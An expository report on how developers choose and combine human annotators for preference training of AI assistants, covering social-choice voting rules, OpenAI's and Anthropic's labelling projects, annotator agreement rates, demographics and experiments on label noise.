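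The claim about accuracy concerns annotators as a source of evidence, and depends on whether the crowd meets the conditions for reliability. Fairness and acceptance have more to do with authority, but acceptance doesn't guarantee fairness, because people sometimes accept a decision that nobody had the right to make for them. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) makes the case for acceptance to companies, arguing that democratic processes can cost them less than scrambling to comply with regulation or losing public trust, and can help settle controversial default behaviours. Coyne is concerned about fairness, because extension lets a few designers decide for everyone else, which risks elitism and paternalism.

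In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a system that lets its operator decide explicitly whose views count, though for detecting toxic comments rather than training an assistant. A model learns from past ratings to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment. The operator specifies the make-up of a jury, and the software draws matching annotators and averages their predicted ratings. It repeats this with 100 juries and takes the median of the averages.

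The researchers asked online moderators to fill 12 jury seats by gender, race and political affiliation, and analysed 16 of the resulting juries. The share of non-White members was 2.9 times that among the dataset's annotators, and the share of non-binary members was 31.5 times as high. The juries and a standard classifier disagreed about whether a comment was toxic in about 14% of cases. Some of that difference may come from the new prediction method rather than the make-up of the juries. But the changed decisions tended to involve more divisive comments, on which pairs of annotators disagreed 46% of the time, compared with 37% for the rest.

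Jury learning meets neither of Coyne's conditions for authority, though Coyne classifies it as authority, because the operator picks the jury and doesn't have to follow it. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could exclude a relevant group or select racist jurors, and they recommend publishing each jury's make-up so that people can object. The software also predicts the jurors' ratings instead of collecting their votes, and the jurors may never have seen the comment.

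The moderators' reasons were mixed as well. Seven mentioned a group's relevant experience or knowledge, which is a reason to treat its members' judgments as evidence. Six mentioned marginalization or historical harm, which is closer to a claim about who deserves a say.

### Combining the answers

A representative pool still leaves the developer to choose a voting rule, a problem that researchers in social choice theory have studied since the 1950s. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 people rank three options. Suppose these people are a panel deciding how an assistant should handle a disputed political question:

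| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | State a view | Give both sides | Decline |
| 4 | State a view | Decline | Give both sides |
| 9 | Give both sides | Decline | State a view |
| 4 | Decline | State a view | Give both sides |
| 2 | Decline | Give both sides | State a view |

Three reasonable rules produce three different winners:

- Borda count, with two points for a first choice and one for a second, gives 25 points to declining, 24 to giving both sides and 20 to stating a view.
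- Instant runoff eliminates declining, which has the fewest first choices. Stating a view then beats giving both sides by 12 to 11.
- Ranked pairs looks at head-to-head contests. Here they form a circle: stating a view beats giving both sides 12 to 11, giving both sides beats declining 13 to 10, and declining beats stating a view 15 to 8. The rule ignores the narrowest win, so giving both sides comes first.

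*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that converting each comparison to a majority label before training changes the reward model's rule from Borda count to Copeland's, which counts how many head-to-head contests each answer wins. In the earlier example with warm, mixed and blunt answers, Borda count chose the mixed answer, but Copeland's rule chooses the warm one, which wins both of its contests 60 to 40. A developer who uses majority labels just to clean up the data may therefore change the assistant's behaviour.

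According to Halpern and colleagues, Borda count favours answers that are broadly acceptable, and critics object that this rewards blandness. Near-copies of an answer, which language models often produce, can also change which answer wins. If 60% of people prefer a warm answer to a blunt one, the warm answer wins. But if a slightly worse copy of the blunt answer is added, and everyone ranks it just below the original, the original beats the warm answer 40% of the time and the copy 100% of the time, for an average of 70%. The warm answer averages 60% and loses.

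The right rule for combining annotators' judgments depends partly on their role. Elections normally count every vote equally, but Conitzer and colleagues note that a developer might give experienced evaluators more weight. Giving them more weight makes sense if annotators provide evidence about facts, but is much harder to justify if they represent the public.

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, want developers to preserve disagreement for its own sake. They cite an analysis of two public datasets in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of examples, and fewer than a quarter of those cases were pure error. When a single decision is needed, they suggest following courts, which issue one binding ruling and record the dissenting opinions.

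### The case against

Developers are responsible for their products, which is a reason for them to keep control. Coyne notes that a company has an interest in its reputation, and perhaps in its own speech. If its designers decide how the assistant behaves, it's also clear whom to blame when something goes wrong. This becomes less clear the more the company defers to its annotators, because it can more easily say that somebody else decided.

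In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes broad public participation in AI governance generally. He argues that it doesn't answer a real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions and takes resources in ways that lead to injustice. He also thinks it creates its own moral blind spots and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that motivate it. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

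Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reply that many arguments against democratizing AI rest on misconceptions, though they accept that it may have drawbacks. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, want AI to be democratically legitimate but worry that direct participation would be costly and burden citizens, so they propose indirect oversight.

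Cost and duplication are convincing objections to using a citizens' panel for most comparisons, such as which of two spreadsheet formulas works. They are less convincing for the few default behaviours that affect how people learn about politics, where the law may leave a company free to do as it likes. A developer could ask a representative panel to set the rules for those behaviours and then have screened annotators apply them. The annotators would then be extending the panel's judgement instead of the designers'.

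### Four requests

Suppose a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a small child. There is a correct answer, so Coyne recommends the evidence role and remarks that designers know no more about dosage than annotators do. Most annotators know little about it, and a dose ten times too high can sound as authoritative as the right one. The developer should choose pharmacists or doctors and test them against reference works. Adding untrained people would mostly add shared mistakes. The company can reasonably apply its own policy on whether the assistant should give a dose at all or send the parent to a pharmacist, because that is a question of caution.

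A user wants to discuss a popular song that contains a slur, and the assistant has to decide whether to repeat the word. Coyne treats this as a question about community standards. The developer should therefore survey a representative sample and record what percentage take offence, since 5% is different from 45%. That sample may include very few members of the group the slur targets, so the developer should also recruit some of them to explain what harm the word does. Even with both groups' answers, someone still has to decide how much offence is too much, such as whether the assistant should repeat the word if 30% of people object.

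Coyne thinks designers can choose between an excited and a neutral tone because it's their product and outsiders aren't entitled to a vote. A small screened team is then the natural choice, and removing annotators who dislike the house style doesn't wrong them. The company may still want evidence of what its customers like. It could also let each user choose a tone, so that users who prefer different tones don't have to agree. But tone isn't always a matter of taste. If someone describes chest pain, a soothing answer might persuade them to stay at home, so choosing the tone in that case calls for medical evidence.

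Coyne's example of a disputed political question is whether an assistant should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Coyne recommends the authority role, while accepting that who won is a matter of fact. Joe Biden won, and no panel should be able to make the assistant say otherwise, however representative its members are. But a panel could decide whether an assistant should answer such questions. The developer would still have to choose a voting rule and the relevant public, which might not be limited to Americans if the assistant has users in many countries.

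One request can raise several kinds of question, so Coyne recommends collecting separate judgements for each, from different people under different instructions. This costs more, and the developer still has to decide how much each judgement counts when they conflict. Those weights can matter a lot. Bai and colleagues collected helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separately, and found that reward models trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other. Coyne says setting the weights raises the same choice between extension, evidence and authority. If the designers alone set them, they still decide how cautious the assistant is, whoever supplied the comparisons.

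## What published labelling projects did and how often their annotators agreed

Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI took increasing control of its annotators. In an early project with language models, it left most of the quality control to a contractor. In later ones, it trained and tested annotators itself, and dismissed some of them. Anthropic then chose to control its annotators less closely, although it knew the alternative, because Dario Amodei and Tom Brown co-wrote both OpenAI's 2019 paper and Anthropic's 2022 paper.

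### A contractor's freelancers, 2019

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on four tasks. In two of them, the model continued a passage from a book, either in a happy tone or with vivid description. In the other two, it summarized news articles or Reddit posts. Annotators saw four versions at a time and picked the best.

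OpenAI bought the labels from Scale AI, a data-labelling company. It gave Scale written instructions and about 100 comparisons that the researchers had labelled. A few trusted Scale annotators learned the task and labelled a large set of examples, and Scale kept the examples on which several of them agreed. Scale mixed these examples in with the real questions it sent to freelancers, and removed freelancers who did badly on the examples.

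The gold labels came mostly from the trusted annotators' consensus, although Scale sometimes checked against a few labels from the researchers. The test therefore couldn't detect a habit that the trusted annotators shared.

The annotators shared a preference for copied text. The summarization models trained on the most labels copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Annotators preferred these models' summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. They also preferred the first three sentences of the original text to the human-written summary 97% of the time for Reddit and 89% for news.

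Annotators had good reason to favor copied sentences, which are usually true. Their instructions told them to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. When the researchers checked a sample of summaries, the copying models were accurate on 26 of 30 Reddit posts and 29 of 30 news articles, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. But the researchers also suspected that annotators were saving time by mainly checking whether a summary copied the text, which is easy to do.

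The researchers thought the setup had made poor labelling harder to detect. Labels fed into training while the model was still learning, so by the time Scale identified a poor worker, the reward model might already have used that person's labels.

To measure agreement, Scale sent 5% of questions to five annotators each, and two researchers labelled a sample of 100 of these. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The paper gives conflicting figures for agreement between researchers and annotators. Its main text gives 38% for happy continuations and 46% for Reddit summaries, but a table in the appendix lists those two figures as agreement between annotators, and gives 44% and 38% for agreement between a researcher and an annotator.

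The table is probably right, since it lists each kind of agreement separately with its margin of error. If so, annotators judging Reddit summaries agreed with one another more often (46%) than with the researchers (38%). A shared preference for copying would produce this difference, but the margins of error are too wide to be sure.

Ziegler and colleagues doubted that collecting more labels and averaging them would solve all of these problems. Annotators often had to choose between an incomplete summary and a clumsy one, and honest people weighed those faults differently. The researchers suggested asking annotators to describe a summary's faults instead. Two people might disagree about which fault was worst, but each could accept that the other had found a real one.

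### Training annotators to agree with researchers, 2020

OpenAI's next summarization project was a direct response. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues defined the goal as summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and they hired annotators because they didn't have time to make all the comparisons themselves. This is a clear case of what Coyne calls extension.

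They stopped feeding labels into training as they arrived and sent annotators large batches instead. They also managed the annotators much more closely:

1. The researchers compared many summaries themselves, hired a few annotators, discussed their disagreements and then drafted instructions for everyone else.
2. New annotators, from the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, went through paid training. For some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept people who met a minimum standard for speed and for agreement with the researchers.
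3. Before comparing two summaries, annotators wrote down what they took each one to mean without seeing the original post. This exposed ambiguities that they might have missed after reading it.
4. Between 10% and 20% of each annotator's questions came from a shared pool. The researchers used these to measure agreement and to show annotators where they differed from others.
5. Throughout the project, the researchers answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and sometimes talked through disagreements on video calls. They dismissed the weakest performers, although leaving out the labels of workers with poor agreement did not improve the reward model.

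In the best-known result, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The standard errors are 2 and 4 points, so the difference could easily be chance. Both figures also come from comparisons between summaries by one small model. Across the training data, annotators agreed with researchers about 73% of the time and with each other 72% of the time. Trained annotators therefore probably agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

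That is close to the best they could have done. If researchers who agree with each other 73% of the time are each right about 84% of the time, as in the earlier calculation, even an annotator who was always right would match a given researcher on only about 84% of comparisons.

Researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two summaries from the same trained model, and about 80% of the time on the easiest, between a model's summary and a human-written one. When they had discussed the comparisons with each other, they agreed about 95% of the time. This suggests that much of their disagreement came from things one of them had missed, rather than from fixed differences in taste. But discussion may also have raised agreement because colleagues defer to each other.

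The new annotators no longer favoured copying on Reddit posts, and simple copying methods did poorly there. Training and regular feedback may have changed what they rewarded. But the researchers had also removed very short and low-quality human-written summaries from the data, so copied text was competing with better summaries. The instructions also differed, so it's hard to say how much of the change came from the choice and training of annotators.

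For news articles, annotators still preferred the article's first three sentences to the human-written summary. This time the researchers checked the comparisons themselves and generally agreed with the annotators. The same preference looked like a bad habit in 2019, but it may partly have been a fair judgement of poor human-written summaries.

The annotators also tended to choose longer summaries. For the larger model, length accounted for about a third of the advantage of training on human feedback over human-written summaries. It is unclear whether the preference for length was a mistake, since a longer summary can cover more of the post and the researchers had not set an ideal length.

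### OpenAI's 40 contractors, 2022

InstructGPT had to handle nearly anything that OpenAI's customers might type, including sensitive subjects. OpenAI therefore wanted annotators who would recognize harmful answers and understand how different groups might react to them. Ouyang and colleagues assessed applicants in four ways:

- Flagging sensitive material. Applicants marked prompts and answers that might provoke strong negative feelings, and the researchers measured how often they agreed with their own labels.
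- Ranking answers. Applicants ranked several answers by overall quality, and the researchers again compared the results with their own.
- Writing. Applicants answered sensitive prompts that required some nuance, and the researchers graded them on a scale from 1 to 7.
- Cultural knowledge. Applicants said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech. OpenAI couldn't legally hire by demographic group, so it used these answers to build a team that covered many groups between them.

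OpenAI set soft cutoffs of 75% for the two agreement tests and 6 out of 7 for writing, but its final choice of contractors was subjective. It hired about 40 through Upwork and Scale AI, keeping the team small so that researchers could communicate closely with people who did the work full-time.

A cutoff of 75% is demanding, given that OpenAI's researchers had agreed with each other on only 73% of summaries in the earlier subset. The test may have used clearer cases, or ones the researchers had already discussed. Chance also affects who passes a short test. On a test of 50 comparisons, an applicant who would agree with the researchers 70% of the time in the long run has about a one in five chance of reaching 75%, and one who would agree 80% of the time has about the same chance of missing it.

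OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors, who produced no training data. These held-out annotators did not take the screening test, but they agreed with each other 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points), compared with 72.6% (±1.5 points) for the screened annotators. Given those margins, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

OpenAI's annotators had a fairly high agreement rate, 72.6%, but people from the same vendors who hadn't taken OpenAI's test had a higher one. A developer therefore can't cite the 72.6% as evidence that the test worked, which undermines one common argument for screening.

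The unscreened group's higher agreement doesn't show that screening lowered agreement, or that the unscreened group gave better labels. The two groups may have judged comparisons of different difficulty. OpenAI hired the unscreened group to evaluate its models, and choosing between a good model's answer and a bad one's is easier than choosing between two answers from the same model. In the summarization project, differences in difficulty had changed agreement by 15 points or more. The screened group might also have disagreed more because OpenAI had chosen people who noticed sensitivities that others would miss. The screening test selected people partly for agreeing with the researchers, which is different from agreeing with each other.

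Having the held-out annotators judge the finished models was a more useful check. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model it started from, about as often as the screened annotators did, so InstructGPT had not just learned the quirks of the people who trained it. But GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions at all, so even people with quite different tastes could agree that InstructGPT was better.

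Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether a reward model could predict the choices of annotators whose data it had not been trained on. They split their annotators into five groups, trained a reward model on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been left out once, with three random starting points each time. The reward models predicted the choices of annotators in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of annotators in the left-out group 69.6% of the time.

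The reward models were 2.8 percentage points less accurate at predicting the preferences of a fifth group of annotators than those of the four groups they were trained on. That gap is small, especially since the annotators agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so most of what the models learned from the four groups also applied to the fifth. But all five groups came from OpenAI's own annotators, who had probably all passed the same screening test. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the models would predict the preferences of people who would have failed it. OpenAI could have tested the models on applicants it had rejected.

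The 40 annotators' choices also depended on OpenAI's priorities at the time. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that project managers and clients often decide which values annotators should prioritize.

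### Anthropic's crowd, 2022

Anthropic restricted who could take part but didn't test applicants' labels. It recruited mainly on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. Workers had to be in the United States and hold a "Masters" qualification, which Amazon awards for a strong record on the site. Bai and colleagues had also tried the general and international MTurk populations, where data quality seemed considerably lower, though they based this on spot checks and did not study it systematically.

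They then kept the prolific workers whose writing did well in spot checks, and banned a few people for very poor work. They also hired through Upwork, with similarly light checks. In the end, about 30 "select" workers regularly received the most important tasks, and a larger group worked less regularly, mostly trying to provoke harmful answers.

About half of the select workers came from Upwork, but the MTurk half usually produced 80–85% of the group's comparisons each week. Anthropic could pay Upwork workers by the hour, while MTurk workers earned money per task, which gave them a reason to finish conversations quickly.

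About 20 people produced some 80% of the roughly 162,000 comparisons in Anthropic's full dataset, an average of about 6,500 each. OpenAI's screened team had about 40 people, so it may well have drawn on more people's judgement than Anthropic's crowd did, depending on how evenly OpenAI's contractors shared the work.

Anthropic's workers were also less independent than the phrase "wisdom of the crowd" suggests. The researchers wrote to the select workers on Slack every day, gave them guidance and discussed difficult cases with them. One message suggested asking the assistant for very short or very long answers and rewarding it for complying. Another suggested treating confident inaccuracy as harmful. Coyne's objection to the Slack channel would be weaker if they had discussed only pay and technical problems there.

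Bai and colleagues tried to measure the quality of the labels. They had workers review each other's conversations and considered using each person's performance as a reviewer to judge their work more generally. But these scores agreed poorly with the researchers' spot checks of the same workers' conversations. This casts some doubt on the researchers' conjecture that people who write well are better judges of answers. The reviewer scores were too noisy to refute it, but the researchers offer no direct evidence for it.

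The researchers later compared some of the workers' choices with their own and found that the two matched about 63% of the time, which they called poor compared with OpenAI's results. The figure comes from about 320 comparisons, so sampling error alone could move it by about 5 points in either direction. The researchers also suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their preference model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. On this sample, the largest preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did.

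The workers liked broken web links even though a page of detailed instructions warned them that the assistant often made up websites and that they should view any link with great suspicion. The page included an invented pet-advice site as an example of a bad answer. Clicking a link takes only a few seconds, but people who are paid by the task lose money by checking.

The preference model also tended to favour confident, detailed answers even when they were wrong. In one test, the researchers wrote two replies to a question about how American presidential elections work. In one, the assistant said it didn't know and suggested searching online. The other was fluent but gave the total number of electors as 270 instead of 538. The model strongly favoured the wrong answer, and it made two other errors of this kind with high confidence. It may have learned from the workers' choices to reward answers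 that sound thorough, but Bai and colleagues caution that the test replies were unlike those in its training data.

InstructGPT had nearly the opposite fault. It hedged too much, perhaps because its annotators were instructed to reward humility. Annotators can share errors whether their pool is tightly or loosely managed, and the instructions may influence which errors they share.

### Who the annotators were

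The three groups of researchers surveyed their annotators, and the results don't match the usual picture of a narrow screened team and a diverse crowd:

| Pool | People surveyed | White | Nationality or location | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summaries (2020) | 21 | 43% | 45% American, 30% Filipino | 43% aged 20–29 |
| OpenAI, InstructGPT (2022) | 19 | 32% | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American | 26% aged 18–24 |
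| Anthropic, general workers (2022) | 115 | 82% | All in the United States | None aged 18–24 |
| Anthropic, select workers (2022) | 28 | 68% | MTurk workers all in the United States | 7% aged 18–24 |

Anthropic's general workers were the largest and most loosely selected of these groups, but in several ways the least varied. Of the 115, ten were Black, three were Asian and only one chose "Hispanic, Latino, or Spanish". The select workers, who did most of the regular work, were somewhat more varied, but they included only one Black person and nobody over 54.

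OpenAI's InstructGPT annotators included people from at least ten countries, although only 19 of about 40 answered a demographic survey. About three quarters of the respondents were under 35 and nearly 90% had a university degree, so they were not representative of people in general. The prompts were almost entirely in English.

How the companies recruited annotators probably affected demographic diversity more than whether they tested them. Anthropic accepted workers without testing their labels, but that alone did not make the group diverse, because it recruited most of them from one website in one country. OpenAI tested people's labels, but it recruited through vendors with workers around the world and asked applicants which cultural groups they understood.

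However, people from many countries may judge answers alike if OpenAI hires them partly because they agree with its researchers. Coyne objects to screening a representative panel for a similar reason.

Volunteers can be a narrow group too. OpenAssistant, an open project from 2023, invited anyone online to write conversations and rank answers, and more than 13,000 people took part. Its organizers reported that about 89% of the annotators identified as male and that their median age was 26. People who volunteer to build an AI assistant also tend to be interested in AI already. The pool was still much more diverse than Anthropic's in some respects, with contributors from around the world and data in 35 languages.

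### Asking two questions instead of one

A developer can also raise agreement by changing the question rather than the annotators. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), a project at Peking University, asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked two answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

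Annotators agreed 61.65% of the time when they had to make a single overall choice. When they answered separate questions, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on harmlessness. Kappa rose from 0.23 for the overall choice to 0.38 for helpfulness and 0.33 for harmlessness.

One of the researchers' examples shows why this might happen. A user asks how to become a serial killer. One answer is a refusal that mentions the legal consequences, while the other is a well-organized reply. Annotators can easily agree that the refusal is safer and that the other answer does more of what the user asked. To pick the better answer overall, they also have to decide how much safety matters compared with following the request, and they may disagree about that.

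Suppose annotators always agree on each quality, but the two qualities conflict in 40% of comparisons. If annotators split evenly over which quality should win in those cases, two of them will agree on only 80% of overall choices. Neither has made a mistake, and they would agree on every comparison if the developer asked about each quality separately.

Dai and colleagues trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. They then trained the assistant to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score below a limit. During training, they increased the penalty for harm when the assistant exceeded the limit and reduced it when the assistant was below it. By setting the limit, the developer decided how to weigh helpfulness against harm, which annotators would otherwise have done case by case.

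That may be an improvement, because a published limit is easier to criticize than thousands of private compromises. It suits a developer who wants annotators to report on each quality and leave the policy to someone else. A panel meant to represent the public would need a different method, since such a panel should decide the trade-off between helpfulness and safety itself.

### Why the rates can't be ranked

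It's tempting to put all these agreement rates in order and conclude that the project at the top had the best annotators. The rates measure different things:

| Project | Who agreed with whom | Options | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, happy continuations | Two researchers | 4 | 62% | 0.49 |
| GPT-2, happy continuations | Two annotators | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| GPT-2, Reddit summaries | Two researchers | 4 | 61% | 0.48 |
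| GPT-2, Reddit summaries | Two annotators | 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
| Summaries (2020), one subset | Annotator and researcher | 2 | 77% | 0.54 |
| Summaries (2020), one subset | Two researchers | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
| Summaries (2020), training data | Annotator and researcher | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
| InstructGPT | Two screened annotators | 2 | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT | Two held-out annotators | 2 | 77.3% | 0.55 |
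| Anthropic | Crowdworker and researcher | 2 | 63% | 0.26 |
| Safe RLHF, one overall choice | Two annotators | 2 | 61.65% | 0.23 |
| Safe RLHF, helpfulness | Two annotators | 2 | 69.00% | 0.38 |
| Safe RLHF, harmlessness | Two annotators | 2 | 66.53% | 0.33 |

Agreement rates depend heavily on the number of options. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other about 61% of the time in 2019, when they chose among four options, and about 73% in 2020, when they chose between two. Kappa, which corrects for agreement by guessing, is nearly the same in both cases. It doesn't correct for other differences in difficulty, though, and picking the best of four similar summaries might be harder than comparing two.

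The difficulty of the comparisons can affect agreement as much as the choice of annotators. If the same annotators agree on 85% of easy comparisons and 65% of hard ones, their overall agreement rate will be 80% when three quarters of the comparisons are easy and 70% when three quarters are hard. Agreement can even fall as the assistant improves, because annotators no longer have obviously bad answers to reject.

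How a project treats close calls also affects how difficult its comparisons are. When calculating agreement, Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons where either person was indifferent. Bai and colleagues included a comparison in their dataset only if the worker expressed more than the weakest available preference. Both rules remove some of the cases on which people are most likely to differ.

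Anthropic's workers also knew better than the researchers what help they wanted, because they wrote the requests themselves and the researchers could only read the conversations afterwards. If a worker asked for a birthday message to a difficult relative and chose the cooler of two drafts, a researcher might have chosen the warmer one and been wrong about what the worker needed. InstructGPT's annotators usually judged answers to other people's prompts, so they could all agree about what a customer wanted and still be wrong.

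The most comparable figures in the table are OpenAI's 73% for summaries and Anthropic's 63%. Both measure how often annotators agreed with researchers when choosing between two options. Screening and training could explain the ten-point gap, but so could the difference between summarizing a post and holding an open-ended conversation, and Anthropic's figure comes from a small sample that its researchers distrusted. OpenAI had also trained its annotators to match its researchers, whereas Anthropic had largely asked its workers to use their own judgement. Even if screening and training caused the entire gap, it would show that OpenAI's annotators were better at predicting what researchers would choose, not that they were better at choosing what users want.

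## Experiments on filtering annotators, noisy labels and repeated labels

Agreement rates measure how similar people's labels are, but developers also need to know how the labels affect the model. Researchers have tested this by removing doubtful labels, adding wrong ones, or asking several people to label the same comparison. They found that a lot of random error does little harm to the model, and that some filters remove useful labels along with bad ones.

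### Dropping labels and people

In OpenAI's summarization project, annotators used a nine-point scale to show which summary they preferred and how confident they were. For each annotator, Stiennon and colleagues found how confident the person had to be for their labels to match the researchers' about 80% of the time. They then tried training the reward model without the labels below that threshold. Low-confidence labels improved the model less than high-confidence ones, but the model was still more accurate when they were included.

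Leaving out the annotators who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either, perhaps because the worst annotators weren't very bad. Even the least proficient agreed with the researchers on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other on such comparisons.

The earlier arithmetic on flipped labels suggests that, in close calls, a small extra batch of labels helps as long as random slips reverse less than about 35% of it. This assumes that slips reverse a fifth of the labels a developer already has, and that training gives every label equal weight. Few people who passed OpenAI's training would have made slips more often than that 35% limit. A pool of untested strangers might include more people who would, so this experiment is weak evidence against filtering such a pool.

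OpenAI's result suggests that Anthropic's milder filter, which removed only the weakest preferences, may have discarded some useful data, though Bai and colleagues didn't report the filter's effect on the model. An alternative is to keep the close comparisons and record how close they were. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* treats "slightly better" as, for example, a 60% preference instead of a 100% one.

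### Asking three annotators

OpenAI collected several labels for some comparisons. On these, the majority vote of three annotators matched the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single annotator.

Using the majority label from three annotators instead of one annotator's label raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, which may seem a small gain for three times the labour. If the researchers were always right and the annotators' errors were independent, the majority would have been right 81% of the time.

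But the researchers can't always have been right. As calculated earlier, their 73% agreement with each other suggests that each was right about 84% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues don't do the rest of the calculation, but their figures allow it. An annotator who matches such a researcher 72% of the time is right about 82% of the time:

0.82 × 0.84 + 0.18 × 0.16 = 0.72

The majority vote of three such annotators is right about 92% of the time but agrees with a researcher only 78% of the time, because the researcher is sometimes wrong.

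| | One annotator is right | Majority of three is right | Majority of three matches a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| If researchers are always right | 72% | 81% | 81% |
| If researchers are right 84% of the time | 82% | 92% | 78% |
| Observed | – | – | 77% |

The second row fits much better. It also predicts that two annotators will agree 71% of the time, and they agreed 72% of the time. If it is right, the majority vote improved accuracy by about ten points, and errors in the researchers' own labels hid half of that improvement.

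The calculation assumes that every comparison has one right answer, that all comparisons are equally hard and that people err independently. It also combines figures from different subsets of the data. Mistakes shared by the annotators could also explain the 77%, even if the researchers were always right.

Another subset fits the assumptions of independent errors and equally hard comparisons less well. On pairs of summaries from one small model, annotators matched researchers 77.7% of the time but each other only 68.6% of the time. Under those assumptions, they should have matched the researchers about 71% of the time. Sampling error could explain part of the difference, and the researchers may have judged easier pairs than those that more than one annotator judged.

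Some comparisons don't have a clear right answer. Seven annotators compared two summaries of a Reddit post by a woman whose mother had left her and who was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law. One summary covered more of the post but wrongly said she had doubts about trying on dresses. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law. Four annotators chose the first and three chose the second. If people in general split the same way, a majority of three would choose the first summary only 61% of the time, so a developer who paid for three labels would learn little about which summary was better.

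### How a reward model can outdo its annotators

A reward model averages over many comparisons, so it can be more reliable than the people it learned from. OpenAI's figures for the same small model's summaries show this:

| | Matches a researcher | Matches an annotator |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 77.7% | 68.6% |
| Larger reward model | 78.0% | 70.8% |
| Majority of at least three annotators | 84.4% | 74.4% |

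The standard errors are about 2 to 4 points, so the reward model's lead over one annotator could be due to chance. Still, the model did about as well as a person who has to be paid for every label, although a group of annotators did better.

Anthropic's largest reward model likewise agreed with the researchers slightly more often than its crowdworkers did, in the small and doubtful sample of about 320 comparisons. Bai and colleagues also tested reward models on a set of comparisons that Anthropic had designed to measure helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Their model chose the better answer 86% of the time, while another group had reported an average human score of 75% on the same set.

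This matches what the mathematics of crowds predicts for random errors, and it supports Anthropic's hope that a developer can get good behaviour from imperfect labels.

But averaging preserves mistakes that annotators share, and the model may exaggerate them. In a test of the summarization model, annotators improved some summaries by shortening them. Other annotators preferred the shorter version about 76% of the time, but the larger reward model did so only 63–66% of the time. It had learned the annotators' general preference for longer summaries and applied it even where a shorter one was better.

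### Adding errors on purpose

Measuring the effect of noise requires knowing which labels are wrong, so Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, introduced the errors themselves. They trained a large reward model on human comparisons and treated its scores as the truth. A much smaller language model then wrote pairs of answers, which they labelled according to the reward model's scores, with a controlled share of errors. They did this for summaries of Reddit posts and for Anthropic's helpfulness conversations.

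They varied the share of wrong labels from 5% to 50% and introduced the errors in three ways:

- Random errors reversed labels with the same probability for every pair, like slips of the mouse.
- Stochastic errors followed the Bradley–Terry formula, so they were more common when two answers had similar scores.
- Gaussian errors came from adding random amounts to the scores before comparing them, which also affected close pairs most.

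The researchers trained the small model on each set of labels with direct preference optimization. They measured its win rate, the share of test prompts on which the large reward model gave its new answer a higher score than an answer from before this training. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

More noise always reduced the win rate. When less than 30% of labels were wrong, another ten percentage points of errors lowered it by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model with 45% of labels wrong, but made it worse with 50% wrong. The three kinds of error did similar harm at the same overall rate.

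The earlier formula for flipped labels predicts roughly this shape. A loosely selected pool of annotators is therefore a reasonable choice when noise is moderate, but a bad one when labels are close to random guesses.

It's harder to tell where a real pool falls on this curve. Gao and colleagues estimate that 20–40% of labels in practice are noisy, but they count any label that differs from a reference, such as an expert's choice, as noise. By that standard, Anthropic's crowd, which agreed with the company's researchers 63% of the time, had 37% noise. If those researchers were right as often as OpenAI's appear to have been, the figure falls to about 31%, and some of that could be differences in taste. The same crowd could therefore be on the flatter part of the curve or close to the steep part, depending on how one counts noise.

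The experiment has other limits. The same large reward model supplied the labels treated as correct and judged the results, so the researchers couldn't detect errors it had learned from its own annotators. They also used fairly small models and tested only one kind of error at a time. People who mislabel answers on purpose are a separate danger because they can concentrate their errors where they do the most damage.

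Gao and colleagues also tried to repair the damage. Stronger versions of two standard techniques for stopping a model from fitting its data too closely generally failed to help. They then removed pairs whose scores were close together:

- Against random errors this did nothing, because close pairs were no more likely than others to have wrong labels.
- Against the other two kinds it helped consistently at a suitable setting, even though it removed more than half of the data.
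- At very strict settings it made the model worse in every case, because too little data remained.

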